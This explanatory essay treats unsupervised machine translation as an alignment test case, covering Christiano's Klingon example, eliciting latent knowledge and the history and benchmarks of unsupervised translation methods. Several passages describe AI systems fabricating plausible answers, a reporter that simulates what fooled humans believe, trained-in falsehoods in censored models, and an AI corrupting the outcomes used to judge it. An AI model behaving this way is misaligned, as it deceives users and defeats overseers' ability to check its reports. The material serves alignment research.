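# Unsupervised translation as a test case for learning human-endorsed behaviour without data

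## What is the translation problem, and why is it an alignment problem?

Unsupervised machine translation is the task of learning to translate between two languages from text in each of them, without seeing any correct translations. Researchers work on it because many pairs of languages have very few translated texts between them. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, proposed the task as a small, concrete version of a problem he expects with advanced AI systems generally. In this problem, a system has learned something that its users don't know and want to be told, but the users could not recognise a correct answer.

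### The Klingon case

Christiano's example uses English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*. Suppose that people have a great deal of monolingual text (text without translations) in each language, but no parallel data (texts paired with their translations). There are also no bilingual speakers who could write or grade translations.

Developers now train a language model on a mixture of the two. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce a loss, summed over all the words of the training text:

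L = − Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. To predict Klingon well, the model has to learn Klingon grammar, and also a lot about what the words refer to and what tends to happen in Klingon stories. Christiano supposes that the model becomes fluent in both English and Klingon. In some sense it then "knows" a lot about both languages, and it should be able to take in a Klingon sentence and express the same idea in English. But every term in the loss measures how well the model predicts the continuation of existing text, English after English or Klingon after Klingon. No term measures how well an English sentence translates a Klingon one, and it is unclear what term to add that would.

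He wants a training objective that gives the model an incentive to try its best, which for him includes explaining. He does not ask for perfect translation, since some Klingon concepts will have no English equivalent and the model will often be unsure what a word means. The model might explain that a phrase is an idiom Klingons use to express great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal familiar to most Klingons, something like a frog, and add that it is not sure. An English reader would learn something from either output, even though neither is a translation in the ordinary sense.

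A translation is faithful if the source determines its claims and a competent bilingual would endorse it. Fabrication, which research papers also call hallucination or confabulation, is fluent, plausible output that the source does not support. If the model writes "frog" without a hedge, and the animal has fur and lives in trees, the English sentence still reads well, and a reader who doesn't know Klingon cannot tell it from a faithful one. An objective that rewards only good English rewards both equally.

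Researchers had already trained translators on monolingual text, and Christiano cited work by Lample and colleagues. He thought such methods would not satisfy him even where they work, for three reasons. First, as far as he knew, none of them could produce a model that describes its uncertainty properly or explains a hard-to-translate expression to a user. Second, he saw no real reason to believe that they use everything the language model has learned, or that they would improve as the models do. He thought their results were impressive but still behind the models' understanding. Third, they are specific to translation, and he wanted general methods that could scale up to harder problems.

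The first reason is out of date, since anyone can now ask a chat model about an idiom and get a hedged paragraph back. In the Klingon case, though, nobody could tell whether the hedges were in the right places, so the objective he asked for would still be missing. His third reason matters most for what follows, because it holds however good machine translation becomes. Even a flawless Klingon translator would leave the more general question unanswered if it relied on some regularity peculiar to human-like languages.

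### Knowing something and saying it

"Knows" here means that the network carries some piece of information and uses it to make predictions. Next-word training determines whether the network does this, but not whether it will state the information when asked. Christiano gives another example, a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Developers can check its predictions against what she says. The model may well build a detailed representation of her thoughts, since that helps it predict her speech. But turning that representation into a description of her thoughts takes further machinery, which the model doesn't need in order to predict her speech well.

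In a follow-up essay, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano turned the point into an experiment that people can run, with French in place of Klingon. Developers train a model fluent in English and French to answer English questions about French sentences. They pretend that they can check answers about grammar and word definitions, but not answers about tone, such as whether the speaker sounds angry or sad. The grid below shows which behaviours this training selects for.

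| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | selected | selected | selected |
| Gives plausible answers | selected | selected | selected |
| Gives accurate answers | selected | selected | unknown |

The grid includes the middle row because a person who knows no French can still reject an answer that is not about tone. Christiano guessed that the experiment would probably fail without that row and had a better chance with it. Training for plausibility removes the models that give obviously unreasonable answers. The remaining models either give true answers about tone or have learned to give false ones that sound plausible, and the open cell in the corner of the grid marks the question of which they do. With French, the developers can then stop pretending that they have no way to check and ask bilingual speakers to grade the answers.

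Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%, and he pointed to a weakness in the analogy that would make even a positive result hard to interpret. Honest explanations of French sentences resemble a model's training text much more than convincing bluffs about French do, so a model might produce honest explanations simply because they are familiar. Familiarity would not help in this way with knowledge that no human has written down.

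Later measurements suggest that ordinary language models can have knowledge they don't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its internal state ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of what it expresses. Across three models, internal scoring consistently measured more knowledge than external scoring, with an average relative gap of 40%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case in Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they must contain the facts. Several techniques made truthful answers more common, but none eliminated the false ones.

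The Qwen3 models are less like the Klingon model than they may seem, because their developers trained them not to say certain things. Nobody has trained the Klingon model to hide anything; it only lacks training to explain. Both studies also relied on correct answers for comparison, which people with only Klingon text would not have.

### What makes it a question of alignment

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is trying to do what its operators want it to do. This definition concerns the system's aims, not its competence. In his essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them. Christiano still calls the assistant aligned, since it was trying to do what the user wanted. By the same standard, a translator that honestly mistakes the furry animal for something like a frog is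 aligned, but one that writes "frog" because readers like a specific noun is misaligned, even if the animal is a frog.

Christiano originally called unsupervised translation a "safety problem" in his title, and readers objected. One thought this implied that bad translations could be dangerous, but Christiano meant that translation poses difficulties similar to ones that could become dangerous in far more capable systems. The phrase in the title is now "(intent) alignment problem", with "intent" included because "alignment" alone can also mean, in this field, matching up two unpaired sets of text.

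The usual way to make a language model try to do what people want is human feedback. People judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Christiano told Filan that he likes to study this technique because it makes plain the underlying assumption that the operator can identify which of two behaviours is better. Someone who knows no Klingon cannot tell which of two English translations of a Klingon sentence is better. Christiano argued that debate between two models does not easily solve this problem either. He suggested a helper model that explains Klingon phrases to a human, but called this a "vague hope".

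The model interprets a Klingon phrase using a very complex hypothesis about the language, spread across its parameters, and the only argument for that hypothesis is that it fitted the data. Christiano expects models outside translation to have knowledge with the same kind of support. Scientists also accept theories because they predict well, but a scientific theory is usually simple enough to write down, so other people can examine it. The model's knowledge is more like intuition. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may have little evidence for this beyond having been right before. To check the Klingon model's intuition about one phrase, a person would have to weigh faint evidence from a vast number of passages in a language they can't read.

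In his example of where this leads, a model predicts from intuition that a certain business plan will make a lot of money, and the user has to decide whether to trust it. Users who don't trust such predictions may be at a growing economic disadvantage, while those who do give up all oversight of the system except looking at the consequences of its advice.

Judging an AI by the consequences of its actions is riskier than it sounds, as Christiano explained to Filan using the example of an AI that writes his emails. He could rate each email before it goes out, but a system that has sent a hundred billion emails may predict much better than he can which ones people will understand. He could instead wait for the reply, or judge after three years how the system's decisions affected the friendship. Waiting longer makes the decisions easier to judge, but it also gives the system more opportunity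 to manipulate whatever he is measuring. A system that learns only from measured outcomes tends to bring about whatever measures well, and to corrupt the measurements in the process.

Hiring a better-informed contractor, such as someone who understands business, helps only when some human already knows what the model knows. Christiano accepts that this is true of most of what a model like GPT knows, because it came from humans. It stops being true once developers train models that search over plans in realistic environments, or that write code on their own and learn from what works. Such a model learns which plans succeed from its own trials, so no human expert has that knowledge. Christiano's Klingon example builds in this situation by stipulating that there are no bilingual speakers, which looks artificial for a human language.

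### When the unknown language is inside the model

In a second form of the problem, the text to translate is the model's own internal state. As a neural network processes a passage, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and position. These numbers must contain whatever the model has worked out about the passage, but nobody can read them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked next, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

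Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem with a toy scenario. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and people choose sequences whose forecast footage looks good. Some of those sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly in such a case, it must in some sense have represented the tampering. The researchers want to train a reporter, an extra component that shares the predictor's computation and answers plain questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

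The problem involves translation because the predictor and the human may represent the world differently. The predictor might keep one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human thinks in terms of where the diamond is, with possible answers like "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A direct translator, as Christiano and colleagues call it, is a reporter that computes the human's variable from the predictor's variables. They contrast it with a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person watching the footage would conclude. Training can use only scenes that people can label reliably, and on those scenes the two reporters give identical answers, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when the footage fools people, which is when the diamond's owner most needs the truth. The human simulator is like a Klingon translator that writes whatever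 its English reader would find most believable.

The two forms of the problem differ in whether anyone could check the answer. A Klingon who learned English could read a translation of Klingon text and confirm or reject it, and the French version of the experiment works because bilinguals can do this for French. Activations have no speakers, so nobody, however well trained, could confirm a description of one in the same way.

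Researchers have nevertheless begun to train on the second form. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that this requires no labels and no human in the loop, but argues that the rebuilding test has a structural gap. The texts do seem to carry some information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B had to name attributes of documents, such as the age group of a blog's author. Under almost every phrasing of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. Researchers can check the answer against the blogger's recorded age group, but that only tests a claim about the blogger. The component that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, and it could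 have guessed the age from a topic it found in the activation, even if the original model never inferred it.

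## How do machines learn to translate without paired examples?

The unsupervised translators that Christiano found impressive but insufficient learn in two stages. First, a program works out a rough bilingual dictionary from the statistics of each language. It then uses the dictionary to build a bad sentence translator, which improves by training on its own output. Two research groups published working versions in October and November 2017, and most later systems use variations of the same method.

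### A dictionary from two separate bodies of text

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts each word's vector until it helps to predict which other words occur nearby. "Dog" and "cat" have many neighbours in common, so their vectors must give similar predictions and end up similar. This relies on an idea the linguist Zellig Harris stated in 1954, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Levy and Goldberg later showed that one popular algorithm in effect compresses a large table. The entry for a word w and a context word c is log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than they would by chance.

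Word vectors for English and German come from separate training runs, so the first number in an English vector doesn't correspond to the first number in a German one. The distances between words are more comparable. *Hund* (dog) lies near *Katze* (cat) and far from *Brot* (bread), as their English counterparts do, because people write similar things about dogs in both languages. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed this similarity even between English and Vietnamese, and used 5,000 known word pairs to compute a mapping from one space to the other. Conneau, Lample and colleagues showed how to compute such a mapping without known word pairs in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017).

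Their mapping is a matrix W that turns a source-language vector x into a vector Wx in the target language's space. They keep W close to orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the whole cloud of words but not stretch it, so the distances between source words survive. To find W they add a second network, the discriminator, which receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped source word and not a target word. Training alternates between two losses, for n source words and m target words:

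L_D = − (1/n) Σ log P(source | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σ log P(target | yⱼ)

L_W = − (1/n) Σ log P(target | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σ log P(source | yⱼ)

Reducing L_D makes the discriminator better at telling the two clouds apart. Reducing L_W changes the rotation to make them harder to tell apart. If the discriminator ends up no better than chance, the rotated source cloud has the same position and shape as the target cloud. Neither loss pairs specific source words with specific target words.

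A toy case with two numbers per word shows how this can yield a dictionary. Suppose the English vectors are dog (4, 1), frog (4, 2) and bread (−1, 4), and the German ones are *Hund* (1, −4), *Frosch* (2, −4) and *Brot* (4, 1). Comparing the raw numbers would wrongly match *Brot* with "dog", since both are (4, 1). But in each language two words lie close together, and the third lies roughly a quarter turn anticlockwise from them, so turning the German points by about 90° lines up the two patterns.

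Rotating a point (a, b) by an angle θ moves it to (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ). Suppose the first stage stops a little short, at about 74°, where cos θ = 0.28 and sin θ = 0.96. The program translates each German word as the English word whose vector is closest in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

| German word | Vector | After the 74° turn | Translation | After the 90° turn | Translation |
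|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hund* | (1, −4) | (4.12, −0.16) | dog | (4, 1) | dog |
| *Brot* | (4, 1) | (0.16, 4.12) | bread | (−1, 4) | bread |
| *Frosch* | (2, −4) | (4.40, 0.80) | dog | (4, 2) | frog |

The 74° turn puts *Frosch* closer to "dog" (cosine 0.998) than to "frog" (0.96). Conneau and colleagues correct such errors by refining the rotation on frequent words only, because rare words have less reliable vectors. If *Frosch* is the rare word here, the program keeps *Hund*–dog and *Brot*–bread as a small dictionary of its own making. It then computes the rotation that brings those pairs as close together as possible. Mathematicians know this as the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

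W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖ = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ

The columns of X and Y are the vectors of the paired words. In two dimensions, the best turn θ satisfies tan θ = Σ(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) / Σ(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂). For the two pairs, the numerator is 17 + 17 and the denominator is 0 + 0, so the turn is exactly 90°. *Frosch* now lands on "frog", although that pair was never in the dictionary. The toy case works because its pattern is lopsided. If the three words were equally far from the centre and evenly spaced around it, three turns would fit equally well, and there would be no way to choose between them from the text alone.

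Real vectors have 300 dimensions, and there some words are the nearest neighbour of a great many others. A program that always picks the nearest word would use these "hubs" as the translation of far too many source words. Conneau and colleagues therefore replace the cosine with an adjusted score:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine similarity between the mapped source word and its ten nearest target words, and r_S(y) is the average between the target word and its ten nearest mapped source words. A hub is close to many words, so its average is high, which lowers its score. The refinement uses only pairs in which each word is the other's best match. Before any refinement, the adjusted score raised Spanish-to-English accuracy from 71.3% to 79.7%.

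The test was to translate 1,500 words, choosing from 200,000 candidates in the other language. From English to French, the unsupervised method was right 82.3% of the time, against 81.1% for a mapping computed from a 5,000-word dictionary. From English to German, it was right 74.0% of the time, against 73.5%. The dictionary mapping was more accurate for more distant languages, with 51.7% against 44.0% for Russian and 42.7% against 32.5% for Chinese. From English to Italian, accuracy was 45.1% with vectors trained on web pages and 66.2% with vectors trained on Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues attributed most of this difference to the text, and suggested that Wikipedias in different languages have similar patterns of co-occurrence.

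### From words to sentences

Translating word by word with such a dictionary conveys the gist. In Conneau and colleagues' Esperanto examples, most of the meaning comes through, but *mi* ("I") becomes "sorry". In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) used this kind of output as the starting point for a sentence translator.

Their network has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from those vectors in whichever language the user selects. Both languages use the same encoder. If it gives a French sentence and its English translation nearly the same vectors, the decoder can translate the French sentence by writing English from its vectors. Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, independently arrived at a similar design, with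 one encoder and a separate decoder for each language.

Two losses push the network towards this. Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, write them most compactly. The first is the denoising loss, where x is a sentence from the source-language text S and y a sentence from the target-language text T:

L_denoise = E_x∈S [− log P_s→s(x | C(x))] + E_y∈T [− log P_t→t(y | C(y))]

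C(x) is a damaged copy of x. To make it, Lample and colleagues (2017) delete each word with a probability of 10% and shuffle the rest so that no word moves more than three places. The network has to restore the original sentence. Without the damage, it could score perfectly by copying the input one word at a time. This degenerate solution would work just as well on a random string of words, so the network would learn nothing about the language.

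The second is the back-translation loss:

L_back = E_y∈T [− log P_s→t(y | u\*(y))] + E_x∈S [− log P_t→s(x | v\*(x))]

Here u\*(y) is the network's current translation of y into the source language, and v\*(x) is its translation of x into the target language. The network translates a real sentence, then trains to recover that sentence from the translation. It therefore always learns to produce sentences that people wrote, even if the translations it works from are very poor.

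This asymmetry lets a poor translator improve. A word-by-word translator might render "a woman with pink hair" as *une femme avec rose cheveux*, with the French words in the wrong order. The pair becomes a training example with bad French as input and good English as output. The French-to-English direction learns from many such examples to produce well-formed English from badly ordered French, and the denoising task has already given it practice at repairing word order. It then translates real French better than the word-by-word translator did. These translations become inputs for training the English-to-French direction, which now starts from better English, and the cycle repeats.

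Lample and colleagues show successive translations of a French caption about a woman *aux cheveux roses*, dressed in black, talking to a man. The word-by-word translation begins "a woman at hair roses". After one round of training, the output has "a woman at glasses", replacing the hair with glasses that the caption doesn't mention. The second round gives "a woman at pink hair" and the third "a woman with pink hair".

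The process can start only if the first translator keeps some information about its input. If it keeps none, its translation doesn't help the network predict the original sentence, so the network does best by ignoring the translation and writing likely sentences. Artetxe and colleagues give this as the reason back-translation would fail from a random start without denoising. They built their initial dictionary more simply than Conneau and colleagues, starting from the numerals that both languages share.

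The encoder could also satisfy both losses by storing French and English sentences in different regions of its vector space, which would make what it learns from denoising useless for translation. In 2017 Lample and colleagues countered this with another discriminator, trained to identify the input language from the encoder's vectors. The 2018 version dropped this discriminator and relied on both languages sharing one encoder and one vocabulary of word fragments, many of which are common to related languages.

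### Scores, with and without parallel data

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which compares an output with a reference translation, a trusted version by a human translator. For n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Software normally pools the counts over a whole test set before computing the score.

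One of the examples from Artetxe and colleagues shows how poorly BLEU measures meaning. The system translated *octobre* as "May", and 1,073 deaths as 1,064. Part of the reference reads "The total number of deaths in October is the highest since April 2008". Replacing "October" with "May" preserves 12 of the 13 words, 10 of the 12 two-word sequences, 8 of the 11 three-word sequences and 6 of the 10 four-word sequences, for a score of 76. Replacing "highest" with "greatest" instead barely changes the meaning, but it breaks the same number of sequences and also scores 76.

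The table gives published scores on standard news test sets. Artetxe and colleagues tested German on the 2014 set and Lample and colleagues on the 2016 set, so their German scores are not directly comparable.

| System | English→French | French→English | English→German | German→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lample and colleagues, 2017, no parallel data | 15.05 | 14.31 | 9.64 | 13.33 |
| The same network, parallel data | 27.97 | 26.13 | 21.33 | 25.61 |
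| Artetxe and colleagues, 2017, no parallel data | 15.13 | 15.56 | 6.55 | 10.21 |
| The same architecture, parallel data | 19.89 | 20.48 | 11.05 | 15.04 |
| Google's GNMT, 2016, parallel data | 38.95 | – | 24.61 | – |
| Lample and colleagues, 2018, no parallel data | 28.1 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 25.2 |

The gap between unsupervised and supervised translation in 2017 depends on the comparison. Artetxe and colleagues' unsupervised system scored within five points of the same architecture trained on parallel data, but they had restricted that architecture so that it could learn without such data, and it was weak by the standards of the day. Their unsupervised system scored almost 24 points below GNMT, then a leading system, in French. Lample and colleagues found that their unsupervised system did about as well as the same network trained on 100,000 sentence pairs.

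Both groups also removed parts of their systems to see which ones mattered. With denoising alone, the system of Artetxe and colleagues scored 5.33 from English to French, below the 6.25 of plain word-by-word substitution. Adding back-translation raised it to 15.13. Lample and colleagues took the output of their own word-by-word translator and used the reference translation to put the words in the best possible order. This scored 10.12. Their trained system scored 15.05 on the same test, so it must have been choosing better words as well as reordering them. On a set of image captions, the full system scored 27.48 after one round, but only 16.76 when it was trained without damaging the input.

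By 2018 the best results came from combining the neural network with an older phrase-based translator, which uses a table of phrases with their probable translations and a language model for the target language. For an input x, the phrase-based translator chooses the output y that maximises P(x | y) P(y), so it can choose a fluent sentence even when the phrase table slightly favours a clumsy one. Lample and colleagues filled the table from aligned word vectors, which gave *Royaume-Uni* a probability of 0.72 of meaning "Britain" and 0.26 of meaning "UK". Many entries were wrong, but the language model kept some of these errors out of the translations, which were then used to build a better table for the next round. The French-to-English score rose from 17.5 with the initial table to 26.2 after one round of back-translation, then levelled off at 27.2 after four.

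Training without parallel data also leaves researchers with no reference translations for deciding when to stop. In 2017 Lample and colleagues instead translated sentences into the other language and back, then used BLEU to compare the results with the originals. Over the course of training, this round-trip score had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with BLEU on real references. When they used it to choose between different settings of the system, the correlation was 0.75. They could calculate these correlations only because they had English–French and English–German references.

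### Pretraining the whole network

Aligned word vectors help the encoder only with single words. In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) first trained the entire network to fill in missing words in monolingual text from both languages. The program selects 15% of the word fragments, replaces most of them with a blank, and trains the network to predict the originals from the words on either side. The two languages share one vocabulary, and each stretch of text is in a single language.

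This task does not require translation. Lample and Conneau attribute part of the transfer between languages to anchor points, which are fragments that both languages use, such as digits and names. In a related test, they trained a language model on Nepali and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Adding English text to the training data reduced perplexity from 157.2 to 140.1. Adding Hindi text instead reduced it to 115.6. Hindi shares a script and many word fragments with Nepali.

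After pretraining, they trained the network with the same denoising and back-translation losses as before. From English to French, a randomly initialised network scored 13.0, one that started with aligned word vectors scored 29.4, and one with a fully pretrained encoder and decoder scored 33.4. From German to English, the three scores were 15.3, 27.3 and 34.3. The losses and the monolingual training text were the same in all three cases, so the gap of about 20 points between random initialisation and full pretraining came from the starting point. Parallel data still gave an advantage. From Romanian to English, the unsupervised system scored 31.8 and the supervised one 38.5.

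### Training a language model on its own translations

Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, dispensed with the aligned vectors, the denoising task and the separate encoder. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and smaller models of the same family. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give GPT-3 a plain instruction to translate, and collect its translations of 2,048 sentences, half in each direction.
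2. Show a model three of these translations at a time as examples, and have it translate about four million new sentences in each direction.
3. Train the model on the results without the examples, so that it learns to translate on request. Then reverse the pairs and train on them again, with the real sentence now as the output.
4. Run 40 rounds of back-translation, each with a million new translations in each direction.

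The only filter on the machine-made pairs discards a pair if one side is more than twice as long as the other, so a fluent translation of the wrong content can pass.

The largest model that went through the whole procedure on its own translations had 1.3 billion parameters. Prompted with examples in step 2, it scored 13.6 BLEU from English to French. Training on its own translations raised the score to 22.2, reversing the pairs raised it to 34.7, and the 40 rounds raised it to 39.1. A version that learned from translations by the full-size GPT-3, with extra monolingual text, reached 42.1, or 41.7 by the variant of BLEU that earlier papers used. GPT-3 itself had scored 25.2 by that variant when asked to translate without examples.

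Han and colleagues concluded that, after pretraining, the models were "merely misaligned rather than deficient in knowledge about French". By "misaligned" they meant that the models were not set up for the task. This bears on Christiano's doubt about whether unsupervised methods draw out what a language model has learned. They had some evidence for their conclusion. When they replaced the machine-made examples in step 2 with real translations, the final score rose only from 39.1 to 39.4, and as few as three real examples did about as well as two thousand. So the model seems to have learned which task to do from the examples, but little French. The large jump after reversing the pairs is harder to interpret, because that step also trains the model on millions of real French sentences as outputs, which may have improved its French as well as drawing out what it already knew. Han and colleagues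 also considered it virtually certain that the pretraining data contained some English–French translations, so the model was not in the position of Christiano's Klingon model.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

General language models have since taken over much of what these systems did. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), developers of neural translators used monolingual text mainly to create extra sentence pairs by back-translation, whereas developers of language models use it for pretraining. Pretraining alone gives a model some ability to translate on request, which parallel data can then improve. By 2021, GPT-3 with a few real translations in its prompt had scored 39.2 from French to English, ahead of the 38.0 of Han and colleagues' best system, but only 32.6 from English to French, against their 41.7.

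Recent unsupervised translators tend to start from a general language model, so comparing the two would partly mean comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) builds on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta that handles English well and Polish poorly. It simulates a language with little text by using only 100,000 Polish sentences. Several models, each trained with a different auxiliary language, jointly produce the translations used in the next round of training. The baseline is the same except that a single model produces the translations. The older method also remains in use. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) still describes unsupervised neural translation as shared word vectors followed by denoising and back-translation, with pretrained language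 models as a better starting point.

### What each loss rewards

Word-vector training rewards predicting neighbouring words, and pretraining rewards predicting missing or following ones. The discriminator's output for a rotation depends on the two clouds of word vectors as wholes, so it would hardly change if "dog" and "frog" traded places. The Procrustes step rewards closeness between word pairs that the program chose itself, and a wrong pair affects the rotation as much as a right one. Denoising rewards repairing a sentence within one language.

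None of these losses has a term for what a sentence means. Only the back-translation loss, L_back, depends on a translated sentence, and it uses the translation only as an input, scoring the sentence that the network recovers from it. A system that always turned *octobre* into "May" and "May" back into *octobre* would incur no loss on that word. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), which applies these methods to codes that artificial agents develop among themselves, nevertheless describes recovery of the original, given robust models, as "validating the translation's accuracy".

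## Is understanding two languages enough to translate between them?

A 2024 version of Christiano's question replaces Klingon with a radio message from another star that contains about as much text as GPT-4's training data. Once a model is fluent in both the alien language and English, its developers prompt it with an alien passage and ask for the same passage in English. Would the model's continuation be a translation?

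The successes of unsupervised translators make it seem possible that understanding two languages is enough to translate between them. But those successes could have several causes, which lead to different predictions for the alien text.

| Possible cause of the successes | Prediction for the alien text |
|---|---|
| Words follow similar patterns of use in any language | The model can translate wherever the aliens write about familiar things |
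| Researchers chose related languages and texts about the same subjects | The model will probably fail |
| The "monolingual" training text contained translations | The model will fail, because no document contains both languages |

Experiments with human languages can't easily answer this question. Any large collection of English and Chinese text includes dictionaries, bilingual pages and translations into third languages, and nobody can reliably filter them all out. It is also hard to interpret a model's failure to translate, because the model may never have connected the two languages, or it may have connected them but not responded to the prompt.

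### Distant languages

The dictionary method of Conneau and colleagues relies on words having roughly the same arrangement in both languages. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested this by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and checking whether the resulting English network had the same shape as the network of the German translations. The shapes differed even for the ten most frequent English nouns. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns, only one had a network with the same shape as that of its Spanish translations.

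Since exact matches were so rare, they measured how far apart two networks are. For each network they computed the matrix L = D − A, where A records which words have a link and D records how many links each word has. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix summarise the network's shape, and the distance between two networks is:

Δ = Σᵢ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

The sum includes just enough of the largest eigenvalues to make up 90% of the total. Three words linked in a chain have eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, while three linked in a triangle have 3, 3 and 0. The distance between the two networks is (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. Networks of the same shape have a distance of 0.

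The table compares this distance with the share of English words that the method translated correctly. For the last column, the method skipped the discriminator and started from words spelled the same in both languages.

| From English to | Δ | Correct, no dictionary (%) | Correct, starting from identical spellings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.07 | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| Polish | 2.56 | 46.83 | 52.63 |
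| Turkish | 3.14 | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| Greek | 5.01 | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| Estonian | 6.61 | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| Finnish | 7.33 | 0.09 | 28.01 |

Accuracy correlates strongly with the distance (about 0.89), though over only eight language pairs. The eighth pair is Estonian and Finnish, which are related. The method was right 29.62% of the time on this pair, so neither language by itself makes the method fail.

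Other results from the same experiments suggest that English and Finnish text contain enough information to match their words, despite the near-zero scores. More text did not help, since a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words still gave an accuracy of zero. But when the program started from identical spellings, it found correct translations for 28% of the words, using the same word vectors that had given near-zero scores. When Søgaard and colleagues shortened the vectors from 300 numbers to 40, accuracy without any dictionary rose to 15.33% for Finnish and 24.17% for Greek, although it fell to 50.33% for Spanish. In about one run in ten, a different random start brought Estonian, Finnish or Greek up to the level of Turkish.

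So the two bodies of text did have enough in common for a partial match, and the search usually missed it. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) gave a similar explanation for pairs such as English and Japanese, where these methods also scored 0%: the first rough matching was too poor for the later refinement to improve on it. Even with a good start, scores are lower for more distant languages, with 28% for Finnish compared with 83% for Spanish.

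Full translation systems show the same decline. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (Kim, Graça and Ney, 2020) tested Lample and Conneau's pretrained system on five languages and compared it with ordinary training on parallel data. The scores are in BLEU, for translation into English.

| From | Parallel data | No parallel data |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 23.8 |
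| Russian | 29.1 | 12.0 |
| Chinese | 26.2 | 1.5 |
| Kazakh | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| Gujarati | 9.9 | 0.6 |

For German, the unsupervised system had 100 million sentences in each language, but a system with 50,000 sentence pairs, plus back-translation, did better. The amount of monolingual text mattered surprisingly little. Training on one million German and English sentences instead of 100 million lowered the score by only about two points.

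### Texts about different things

Conneau and colleagues had done best with Wikipedia text in both languages. Søgaard and colleagues tried other combinations of parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents for English and Spanish, cut to the same size. The method worked when the text in both languages was of the same kind, but accuracy was close to zero when it wasn't.

Kim and colleagues found the same sensitivity in complete translation systems. Their German-to-English system scored 23.3 when trained on news in both languages, but 11.5 when trained on English news and German political documents. For Russian, the same change reduced the score from 11.9 to 2.3.

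Even two collections of news can differ too much for unsupervised translation to work well. Most of the Chinese text behind the score of 1.5 came from newspaper agencies between 1995 and 2008, whereas the English came from recent news websites. Kim and colleagues tried again with a smaller collection of 1.7 million sentences in each language, all from news websites and mostly from the same years. The Chinese-to-English score rose from 1.5 to 5.4, and the English-to-Chinese score from 2.5 to 15.1. The original low scores were therefore partly due to the mismatch between the texts, and not only to the distance between the languages.

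Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, varied how closely the training texts in the two languages matched. They started with United Nations documents that people had translated into several languages. In one condition, the unsupervised system received the same documents in both languages, without being told which sentences corresponded. In another, it received half of the collection in the foreign language and the other half in English, so no sentence's translation was included. They also paired UN documents with English text from the web, and finally used web text for both languages. Their system was an earlier design than the one Kim and colleagues used, and it starts from aligned word and phrase vectors.

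| Training text | Russian→English | French→English |
|---|---|---|
| UN documents, with the pairing given | 26.9 | 29.9 |
| The same documents, pairing withheld | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Different halves of the UN documents | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Foreign UN documents, English web text | 0.7 | 3.9 |
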